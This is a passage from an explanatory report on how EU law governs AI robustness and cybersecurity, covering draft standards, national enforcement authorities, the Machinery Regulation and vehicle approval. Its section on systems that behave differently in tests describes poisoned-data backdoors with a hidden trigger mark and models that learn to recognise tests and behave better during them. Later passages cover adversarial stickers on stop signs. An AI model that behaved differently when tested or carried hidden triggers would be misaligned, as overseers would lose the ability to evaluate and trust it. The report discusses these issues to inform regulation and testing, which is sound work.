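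The developer would still need to do separate work for each standard. Testing with fifty preset blurs is a poor substitute for testing against an attacker, who can adapt. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which pixels to change, while one who can only submit photos has to use trial and error. The cybersecurity draft therefore includes a clause on what the tester assumes the attacker knows. A robustness test doesn't need that assumption, but it needs good evidence of how much blur patients' photos usually have.

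The remedies also differ. Rejecting blurred photos would not stop an attacker whose altered photo is sharp. Limiting how many photos a patient can submit would slow an attacker's trial and error but would not help a patient with shaky hands. The cybersecurity draft also covers whether someone tampered with the training photos or could extract patients' data from the model, neither of which the blur test would reveal.

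The developer may need another standard just to measure accuracy. JTC 21's Working Group 3 has a draft on evaluating computer vision systems, prEN 18281, which was open for comment in Germany from April to June 2026.

### Systems that behave differently in tests and in use

The cybersecurity draft covers one version of this problem. An attacker who can tamper with the training photos may be able to plant a "backdoor", so that the software labels moles correctly unless a small mark appears in the corner of the photo. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because the test photos don't have the mark. The draft's measures against data poisoning apply to this attack, but a tester who doesn't know the mark may still fail to find the backdoor.

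The draft is much harder to apply when no attacker is involved. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities", but a model might learn during training to recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone intending it.

The act doesn't define model flaws, so the clause on them might still cover flaws that an attacker can't use. But the test that seems to correspond to this clause is for "model or algorithm exploitation", which suggests that the clause is about flaws an attacker can use. Nolte and colleagues also interpret the act this way.

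The robustness standard could cover such a system, depending on what Working Group 4 writes. Robustness tests usually compare a model's results on normal and disturbed inputs, and a model that recognises tests could do well on both. The standard would therefore need to require more, such as disguising tests as ordinary use or comparing test results with records from real use.

Other standards in the series could help with the second approach. The logging standard covers records of what a system does, and the Commission asked for the quality management standard to include monitoring after sale. The records and monitoring could reveal a difference in behaviour, but only once people were relying on the system.

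### Why the standards are late

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request, numbered C(2025) 3871 in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The new deadline was August 2026, the same month the high-risk rules were due to apply. In slides for the Council of the EU, JTC 21's secretariat projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, which would have left companies little or no time to use them before the rules applied.

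The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the standards, which are the first of their kind, and to the time a wide range of participants needed to agree. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations are plausible, and the shortage seems to affect robustness in particular. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European work on standards, publicly appealed in *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* for experts in both subjects to join JTC 21.

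In autumn 2025 the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC tried to speed things up. On 30 September they postponed new JTC 21 projects that the Commission hadn't requested. Two weeks later they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures, which aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026:

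- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the full working groups would then see them for final comments.
- If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second vote.

According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up a plan in response. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and stressed that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But it said that if a draft skipped the second vote, comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard. A hospital that noticed the draft had omitted an attack might therefore have to wait for the second edition to see it added. However, a calendar that JTC 21 presented in November still set aside time for dealing with comments, under strict limits, so some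 may change the first edition.

The Commission also decided to check every requested draft before its public enquiry, which delayed the cybersecurity draft. In late 2025, the Commission found that this draft didn't yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so Working Group 5 had to rewrite it extensively. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than a year after the original deadline for the finished standard. The early check was probably still worthwhile, since a published standard would not give companies a presumption of conformity if the Commission refused to cite it in the Official Journal.

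The first AI Act standard came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to comply with the act. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously in October 2025, nine months earlier. CEN-CENELEC described the remaining AI standards as on the "final stretch" in a headline in its October newsletter. In November it announced the first two standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, which deal with ordinary product security, but no standard on AI robustness or cybersecurity had come out by 20 November.

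Postponing Article 15 has given the committee more time. If the robustness standard also takes nine months from agreed text to publication, Working Group 4 will need to agree on the text by about March 2027 for the standard to be published before the first high-risk rules apply that December. Companies would want it sooner so they have time to run the tests.

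## Which national authorities enforce the AI Act

Once the standards are ready, national authorities will do most of the work of checking whether AI systems meet them. The AI Act lets each country choose its own authorities. Germany picked its telecoms regulator, Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, and Spain created a new agency for AI. The Netherlands and France plan to divide the work among existing regulators.

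### What each country must set up

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority vets and monitors notified bodies. A country may give this job and market surveillance to the same authority. Each country must also choose a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, the European Commission and other countries.

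Countries can appoint "any kind of public entity", according to the European Commission's *Recital 153*, but the authorities must act independently and impartially. They also need enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Few existing agencies know all these subjects, so a cybersecurity agency may have to learn about discrimination, and a data-protection authority about product testing. Every two years, each country must report to the Commission on whether its authorities have adequate money and staff.

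Article 74 limits which authorities a country can choose to enforce the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* explains that, by default, existing product regulators also oversee high-risk AI in the products they regulate. For example, the authority that inspects lifts also checks high-risk AI in lifts. A country may choose a different authority if it makes sure that authority coordinates with the existing regulator. Financial supervisors likewise oversee high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services. For certain AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections, a country must choose either a data-protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

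The body a country chooses has the usual powers of a market surveillance authority and can access the data used for training and testing. It can see the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If a system learned its behaviour from data, the code may be less informative than the data and test results.

Article 77 gives a role to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. They can obtain documents that companies or authorities keep under the act if they need them for their own work. Since the European Union's 2026 amendment, they must request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the company if necessary. The rights bodies and the market surveillance authority must also help each other. EDRi, a network of digital rights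 groups, lists this oversight among the safeguards that the amendment "weakens or complicates" in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Under the AI Act, the rights bodies now depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority responds, though they keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly.

### Germany's telecoms regulator

Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and other networks, responsible for every AI system that the law doesn't assign to another authority. The agency's remit includes AI in radio equipment and certain systems used in education, critical infrastructure and worker management (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

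Existing regulators remain responsible for the products they already inspect. The financial supervisor, BaFin, oversees AI directly connected with regulated financial business, and state media authorities oversee AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. The Bundesnetzagentur calls this a "hybrid approach". It argues that the body with the most relevant expertise should do the checking and that companies should keep their existing contacts. A new centre at the agency advises the other authorities on difficult cases and tries to keep their interpretations consistent. In a speech to parliament, the federal government also described the agency as the place where Germany would pool its AI expertise.

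The government had considered other candidates. A study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a foundation, advised against creating a new authority because this would take too long and weaken early oversight. It examined four existing agencies and found that two, the competition authority and the BSI (Germany's federal cybersecurity agency), lacked the independence the AI Act requires.

The data-protection commissioner was independent, but the ministry passed over that office too in its draft. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, which researches digital society, the draft said that the ministry wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities and that data-protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation. The second reason is stronger, since the law splits responsibilities among many authorities anyway. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which reviews the cost of German legislation,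 accepted that the ministry had examined alternatives and explained its choice.

The BSI is the notifying authority for biometric AI, such as facial recognition, until Germany names its authority for the Cyber Resilience Act. That authority will then take over the task.

Independence matters most where the state itself uses AI. Sombetzki's *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (2025) called for independent and competent oversight of high-risk AI in sensitive areas of government. The final German law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), creates a three-member chamber for AI in policing, border control, courts and democratic processes. The chamber takes no outside instructions, and staff working for it answer only to its members. But those members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur,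 so the chamber's independence from the rest of the agency is limited.

The law also makes an exception for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two don't agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry would then be judging part of its own administration, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Article 70 requires.

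The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government's bill, gives detailed estimates of staff and costs:

| Body | New posts | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €6.2 million, plus €6.3 million to run IT systems and a testing scheme for companies |
| BSI | 13 | €2.5 million |
| ZITiS, which develops technology for the security services | 8 | €1.5 million |
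| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0 million |

Forty-three posts is not many for the Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises AI systems in hiring, education and infrastructure, coordinates dozens of other regulators and handles complaints from the whole country. About ten of the posts are for support functions. The bill estimated the yearly cost for all levels of government at about €49 million, two-thirds of which falls on the states and municipalities, so the quality of German enforcement will depend heavily on authorities outside the agency.

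Business groups worried about this division of work. In April 2026, the association of German chambers of commerce complained that companies couldn't easily tell which authority was responsible for what (DIHK, 2026). One clause could have been read as requiring the offices that license insurance brokers to inspect AI, but the final law excludes those brokers from the clause. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, a statement from the digital industry association, called the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur pragmatic but warned of fragmented supervision across the 16 states, which supervise AI in their own public bodies.

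Only the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, backed the amended bill in committee, while the AfD and the Greens voted against it and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag.

### Italy's cybersecurity agency

Italy was the first EU country to pass a national law implementing the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how each country implements it. The law took effect on 10 October 2025. It names the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which promotes digital services in government, as notifying authority.

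ACN can therefore order a product off the market, which cybersecurity agencies such as CISA cannot do. It can also investigate an attack on an AI system without borrowing experts from another agency. But many of the systems it supervises can do harm without being attacked, and ACN's experience with attacks won't help much if, for example, an exam-marking program consistently gives some pupils the wrong grade.

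An obvious objection to Italy's ACN is that it isn't independent, since it answers to the prime minister. The Bertelsmann Stiftung had rejected Germany's BSI for the role because it wasn't independent enough. The two countries considered the same kind of agency under the same EU law and reached opposite decisions, but the agencies have different legal foundations, so the German finding doesn't settle the Italian case.

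### Spain, the Netherlands and France

Spain created AESIA in 2023, before the act was final, as an autonomous agency attached to its digital ministry, which gave it a head start over countries that waited. AESIA has no older duties to work around, so it can recruit for AI from the beginning, and it has already written guidance for companies. But it has no long record of inspecting products, and other regulators still supervise their own sectors. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the official list of contact points, still marked Spain's designation as awaiting final adoption.

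The Dutch government published a draft law in April 2026 that would have ten existing authorities, including two financial supervisors, enforce the AI Act. Each would act as both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The data-protection authority (AP) and the digital-infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), which had earlier recommended an integrated approach to supervision, would coordinate them, with the RDI as the single point of contact. The AP has expertise in personal data and the RDI in technical equipment, so neither has to master both fields. However, a company may have to deal with several authorities, and the coordinators may disagree.

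France also wants to extend the duties of its existing regulators. Under its legislative proposal, the consumer-protection and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF) would coordinate them and act as the single point of contact. The data-protection authority (CNIL) and the cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) would contribute in their own fields. This design is the closest to ordinary product-safety oversight because the DGCCRF already inspects consumer goods, but the directorate would rely on other bodies for much of the technical knowledge.

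The table gives the position in June 2026, except for Germany, whose law came a month later.

| Country | Main market surveillance authority | Notifying authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, with sector regulators | Existing authorities under product law, and the BSI for biometric AI for now | In force |
| Italy | ACN | AgID | In force |
| Spain | AESIA, with sector regulators | Directorate-General for AI (proposed) | Agency at work, draft law pending |
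| Netherlands | Ten authorities, coordinated by the AP and RDI | The same ten authorities | Draft law |
| France | Existing regulators, coordinated by the DGCCRF | Existing notifying authorities | Legislative proposal |

### A hiring tool under two laws

Article 52 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act lets each country choose the authorities that enforce it. For high-risk AI, however, Article 52(14) gives that job to the authority that enforces the AI Act, so the same authority inspects a product's AI and its cybersecurity. The AI Act authority must cooperate with the country's main authority for the Cyber Resilience Act and pass on any findings that authority needs.

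Suppose a software company sells a payroll program and an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and employers install both on their own computers. The year is 2028, so the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply in full. The payroll program contains no AI, so the Cyber Resilience Act authority checks its security. The hiring tool is high-risk, so the AI Act authority checks its security, accuracy and robustness.

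In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises an AI hiring tool if the employer is a private company. This includes banks, because hiring staff isn't a regulated financial activity. If a state university uses the tool, the responsible authority depends on that state's law. In Italy, ACN would supervise the tool.

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the tool's login page to raise a friend's score. The company must report the flaw to ENISA and a national response team. In Germany, that team belongs to the BSI, but the Bundesnetzagentur has the power to order a correction or recall. The Bundesnetzagentur can ask the response team or ENISA to analyse the product, but it has to wait for the answer. In Italy, the response team is part of ACN, so the agency that receives the report can also order a correction or recall.

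The Italian arrangement looks better in this case, but less natural if nobody attacks the tool and it has learned to rank women below equally qualified men. ACN would then have to judge discrimination in hiring, as would Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. An equality body could request the documents under Article 77, and Germany's central complaints office must forward complaints that concern such a body. In either country the market surveillance authority decides whether the tool stays on the market, so it needs to understand both problems or know whom to ask.

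It is less clear who would enforce the Cyber Resilience Act if the hiring tool and its underlying model came from the same developer. The EU's AI Office would then supervise the tool under the AI Act, but Article 52(14) of the Cyber Resilience Act refers to authorities that countries have designated.

### How many countries have named their authorities

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name both kinds of authority. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations. In September, Ireland announced that it had named some 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few countries fully ready (Euronews, 2025).

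As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had named none. The nine include Italy, Slovenia and Finland, whose laws took effect after the deadline, so at most six of the 27 countries seem to have met it. Germany's law has since brought the total to at least ten. Poland may have followed, since its lower house passed a law in June to create a new AI commission.

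Other counts give quite different results:

- The Commission's official list had eight contact points in spring 2026, three of them awaiting final adoption. Shadow AI Watch (2026) cites the same total from the European Parliament's research service. The list left out Denmark and Finland, although both already had laws in force.
- The law firm CMS, in CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, counted about 2,000 bodies and concluded that every country had complied. Its figure includes the existing regulators for 38 categories of product, such as local inspectorates, which gain AI duties through Article 74.
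- Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, lists 72 bodies in 30 European countries, of which 41 are market surveillance authorities.

The count of nine or ten is most useful to a company checking whether a country has settled its system. The figure of 2,000 better indicates how many inspectorates may eventually have to deal with AI. Most of them have never done so.

All 27 countries have named their fundamental-rights bodies under Article 77. This was easier than naming market surveillance authorities, because the fundamental-rights bodies already existed and gained only a right to information. If a country misses the deadline for naming its market surveillance authorities, the Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against it.

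### Whether the choice of authority changes enforcement

Nobody can yet compare how well these authorities enforce the high-risk rules, because the first of those rules apply only from December 2027. Parliamentary researchers quoted by Shadow AI Watch warn that the decentralised pattern could lead to "uneven enforcement". That is a reasonable prediction, but we can't infer from it whether a telecoms regulator will enforce the rules better than a cybersecurity agency.

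Even grouping the countries is difficult. Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of the 30 countries as "federated", meaning several regulators share the work, and about 27% as "centralised". Germany and the Netherlands are classed as centralised and Italy as federated. But Germany's Bundesnetzagentur describes its own system as hybrid, and the Dutch draft divides the work among ten authorities, so comparing enforcement by these labels could easily mislead.

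The choice of main authority may matter less than the debate suggests. In all five countries, existing inspectors remain responsible for most physical products, whichever body is chosen. A company also can't escape a strict authority by basing itself in a lenient country, since any country where it sells the product can investigate. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, if a company fails to fix a non-compliant product, a national authority can ban or recall it. If neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, all the other countries must restrict the product too. One capable authority could therefore protect people in countries whose own authorities had missed the problem.

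The choice of authority probably matters more for software in hiring, education and policing, where no product inspector existed before. There the new authority decides which complaints to pursue and which experts to hire. An agency used to handling intrusions may look for them first and be slower to notice a system that nobody attacked and that works as built but has the wrong objective. This is a guess about institutional habits, and good recruitment could prove it wrong.

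Some evidence should be available before the high-risk rules apply. Germany's independent chamber must send parliament its first annual report by 31 March 2027, and the next national reports on staffing and funding are due in August 2027.

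## Self-learning machines under the EU Machinery Regulation

Inspectors who check the AI in factory machines will mostly apply the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, rather than the AI Act. From 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers equipment with powered moving parts, from circular saws to packing robots, but not cars, aircraft or most household appliances. In 2020, the European Commission reported that EU product-safety law, including the 2006 directive, had gaps in dealing with AI, robotics and connected devices.

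The new regulation is still a safety law, meant to stop machines from injuring people. But manufacturers must now also protect machines against tampering and limit what the machines can learn. Since the July 2026 amendment, it has been the main law on AI in machines.

### Which learned safety systems need an independent check

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm that packs boxes next to people. A camera monitors the area, and software that has learned to recognise people stops the arm when someone comes close. Stopping the arm is a "safety function", meaning that its failure could increase the risk of injury.

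Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for the categories in Part A of Annex I they must use a notified body, whichever standards they follow. Part A includes vehicle lifts and two entries on machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such a safety system built in, and the notified body needs to check only that system. If a robot arm's manufacturer buys a person-detector that a notified body has already assessed, the arm doesn't need another independent check just because it contains the detector.

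Part B covers ordinary devices for detecting people, such as light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Union says it treats learned systems more strictly because their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data can make harm more likely and more severe.

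The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". According to Cristal Standards (2025), a website about product standards, the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that learned during development and then stayed fixed. Most machine-learning products stay fixed after development.

A recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A fixed person-detector fits this description only partly, because it can no longer learn but nobody programmed its rules. The word "behaviour" supports the narrow interpretation, which excludes fixed detectors because their behaviour doesn't evolve in use, while the EU's reasons for the rule support including them, because they can be just as opaque and dependent on their training data. A cautious manufacturer would use a notified body to avoid skipping a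 compulsory check if the narrow interpretation proved wrong.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

Annex III contains the safety requirements themselves. Control systems must prevent hazardous situations from arising, and neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control logic may lead to one. Section 1.2.1 adds several rules that matter for machines that learn:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
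- A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Its software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, nothing may prevent any machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A machine that reversed its operator's corrections, such as a heating controller that undid a caretaker's changes, would break the regulation's rules. These rules are more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act, which doesn't mention limits on learning or a stop command.

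The wording is strict, but when current technology can't achieve the objectives in Annex III, the manufacturer only has to come as close to them as possible.

### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 requires protection against "accidental or intentional corruption", meaning damage or unwanted changes to the software, data or hardware that a machine's safety depends on. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. Under section 1.2.1, a log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard.

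The AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, but under the Machinery Regulation a manufacturer can address both in the same risk assessment. For example, a failed update or an intruder could damage the same file, so it needs protection from both.

These duties cover only threats to safety. An intruder who copies the robot arm's production data may endanger nobody, so preventing that is left to other laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, a connected robot arm will have to comply with both that act and the Machinery Regulation. The Cyber Resilience Act's shortcut for high-risk AI doesn't extend to the Machinery Regulation's requirement for protection against corruption. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can help to prove that protection, as far as the certificate covers the same requirements.

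CENELEC's committee on the electrical safety of machinery is writing EN 50742, a standard for protection against corruption, separately from JTC 21's work on AI. The committee started in summer 2024, and the final draft had reached the voting stage by October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software.

The draft in CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) assumes that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". A robot arm, for example, can already hit someone, and an intruder can only defeat the measures that prevent it. This simplification is useful because machine builders can start from their existing list of hazards. But it works only if that list includes everything the arm could do without its software limits, such as swinging into a walkway it normally never reaches.

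The draft also assumes that the probability of an attack can't be predicted, so the manufacturer considers the machine's exposure, the attacker's likely capability and the time available to the attacker, as IBF Solutions explains. The manufacturer then gives each safety function a security level from 0, for a completely isolated network, to 3, for a highly probable or almost certain attack. Manufacturers that already use IEC 62443, a series of industrial cybersecurity standards, can follow those instead. If a machine can't reasonably keep a digital log, physical evidence such as a broken seal is enough.

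The draft standard EN 50742 covers only section 1.1.9 of the regulation and the parts of section 1.2.1 on outside influences and intervention logs, according to its catalogue entry, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026). A manufacturer that follows the standard would therefore get no presumption of conformity with the regulation's limits on learning. None of the draft's clause headings mentions machine learning.

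### A risk assessment for the robot arm

Suppose the detector is designed to stop the arm when a person comes within 1.2 metres of the arm's reach. A worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The detector takes 0.2 seconds to recognise the worker, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The worker covers 0.8 metres in that time and is still 0.4 metres outside the arm's reach when it stops.

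If the detector misses one approach in 10,000 and people approach the arm 200 times a day, it will miss someone about every 50 days. The regulation doesn't set an acceptable miss rate, so the notified body has to judge whether the manufacturer has done enough.

The manufacturer must first try to remove the hazard, for instance by making the arm so light and slow that a blow can't injure anyone. If that isn't possible, it must add protective measures. It must also warn users about any remaining risk. For protection, it could add a laser scanner that stops the arm for any object, human or not. If the scanner also misses one approach in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both devices will miss the same person about once in 1,400 years. They will do so far more often if one cause can make both fail, such as a pallet that hides a crouching worker.

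Tampering could make a working detector useless. A technician tired of needless stops might use the maintenance password to cut the distance that triggers a stop from 1.2 metres to 0.5. A worker who covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops would then reach it while it was still moving. An intruder could make the same change over the internet, and a faulty update could make it by accident. The manufacturer has to protect the setting in all three cases, perhaps by making the arm reject any distance below one metre. The arm must also record the change so that an inspector can later see what happened.

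A shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector would be harder to deal with. The pattern doesn't change the software, so passwords and encryption wouldn't help. If such an attack is reasonably foreseeable, the arm must withstand it, which again might require a second sensor.

Now suppose the arm keeps learning after sale to make fewer needless stops. Waiting for a clearer image avoids false alarms, so the detector learns to wait, and over several months its detection time rises from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The worker now walks 1.44 metres before the arm stops, more than the 1.2 metres available, even though nothing has broken and nobody has tampered with the arm. This is misalignment, because the manufacturer wanted fewer needless stops only if people stayed safe.

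The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable at the time of sale. A company could argue that it intended the machine to stop less often, not later. But the ban on hazardous changes to settings or rules is not limited to intended changes, and neither is the general duty to prevent hazardous situations. The Machinery Regulation therefore covers this case more clearly than Article 15 does.

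To comply, the manufacturer could test every updated detector on a fixed set of recordings and reject any that took longer than 0.3 seconds. This would catch the gradual delay, but not a new weakness that the recordings didn't show. The regulation doesn't specify a test for finding unwanted learned behaviour.

An inspector could use the decision data to see how the detector slowed down, but the manufacturer only has to keep it for a year, so data from the early months might be missing after a later accident. The regulation requires the data solely so that authorities can check compliance, and this rule does not give an injured worker the right to see it.

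Article 45 requires national market surveillance authorities to act against a machine that endangers people, even if it meets every safety requirement. An authority could therefore act against a misaligned robot arm without proving that it broke a particular technical rule.

Learning doesn't count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer planned it. The packing company would take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it retrained the detector in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned, and this created a hazard that required new guards and changes to the safety controls.

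### How the 2026 amendment changed the rules

Under the original AI Act, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment moved machinery to the list in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The European Union cited possible overlaps between the two laws and the "specific nature" of machinery. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of the Section B product it belongs to.

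The Commission must instead add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text within two months, or four if either extends the period. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI.

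The AI Act's fines no longer apply to these systems, and each country sets its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation. Equality bodies also lose their right under Article 77 of the AI Act to request documents about these systems. This loss could matter if a person-detector worked less well for people with darker skin, although the new machinery requirements should still reflect the AI Act's rules on training data.

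A narrow interpretation of "self-evolving" could also exclude many fixed detectors from the new requirements, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an independent check.

### Reactions from industry and safety bodies

VDMA, which represents German machine builders, insisted on moving machinery to Section B. In a position paper written during the negotiations, it said it would rather keep the original AI Act than accept a "halfway solution", which it expected to cause more confusion. It also argued that machine safety was already strictly regulated, including where AI was involved. The final law moved machinery to Section B, but it also requires the Commission to change the safety requirements, and VDMA had opposed adding wording about such changes.

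Industry groups also complained about cost. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from Germany's electrical industry association, cites a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in extra compliance costs for one high-risk AI product. The estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400 if the company can use its existing management systems, though ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. Machine builders already have to assess risks, so the lower range may be more relevant to many of them.

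DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry group, welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. It probably overstates the change, because the AI Act had already allowed manufacturers to show compliance with both laws through a single procedure, and many of the Act's requirements will return in the Machinery Regulation.

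Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators dealt with last-minute proposals to exempt machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation (KAN), also describes the change as "presented at short notice" and long contentious.

EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, accepts in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that lawmakers meant to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not remove them, but expects the effect on safety to depend on what the Commission writes. Manufacturers can't wait for that text before assessing their machines. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

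## Approving vehicles that drive themselves

A manufacturer can assess most machines itself, but it can't sell a new model of car in the EU until a public authority approves the design. In this process, called type approval, the manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state and supplies documents and sample vehicles. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, tests the samples and audits the company. If the model passes, the manufacturer can sell identical cars throughout the EU. The authority also checks that production cars still match the approved design.

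The AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to this system. Cars have been on the act's Section B list from the beginning (machinery joined in July 2026), so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to their AI. Instead, the Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts cars, because they already had their own cybersecurity rules.

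### Faults, misjudgements and attacks

Car engineers use a different international standard for each of these causes of harm:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns parts or software that fail. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. A higher rating requires more rigorous design and testing.
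- ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It concerns harm that occurs although nothing has failed, for example because low sun hides a cyclist from a working camera. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" such as the low sun and test how the car copes with them.
- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Engineers work out what an attacker might target, how the attacker could reach it, how difficult that would be and how much damage it would do.

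Suppose a driverless shuttle with standing passengers approaches a junction at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, so it needs about 26 metres to stop. That braking rate is the normal limit for vehicles with standing passengers in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for driverless vehicles. The shuttle usually recognises a stop sign from 60 metres away, but today it fails to recognise one at that distance.

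The sign may have faded so much that the software recognises it only from 15 metres. The shuttle would then cross the stop line at about 26 km/h, unless it braked hard enough to throw passengers to the floor. An analysis of faults would miss this because the camera and software both work as designed. A SOTIF analysis should catch it, since worn signs are an obvious triggering condition. Engineers would test the software on signs with different amounts of wear. They might then give the shuttle a map of every stop sign on its route, or make it slow down at all junctions.

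A driverless shuttle's camera may have a loose connector and send a frozen image. Engineers would find this hazard in the functional safety analysis and rate it as serious, partly because the shuttle has no driver to step in. They might then add a second camera. The EU regulation requires the system to detect its own faults and stop safely if it can no longer drive. The approval authority can check this by feeding the system signals that imitate a fault.

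Or someone may have put stickers on the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car. The cybersecurity analysis should catch this, but only if the engineers treat the street as a route for attack. The attacker never touches the shuttle's electronics, so a team that focuses on passwords and wireless connections could overlook it. The SOTIF team might find the same weakness by testing signs with graffiti on them, although ordinary graffiti is much less likely to cause a misreading than a pattern designed to cause one.

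The map would help in every case, but it also creates new problems. Road workers may put up a temporary stop sign that isn't on the map, a memory fault may corrupt the map, and an intruder may delete signs from it. The engineers would therefore have to repeat each analysis for the map.

### UN rules on hacking and software updates

Many of the EU's technical rules for cars come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations includes countries well beyond Europe. Countries that apply a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals.

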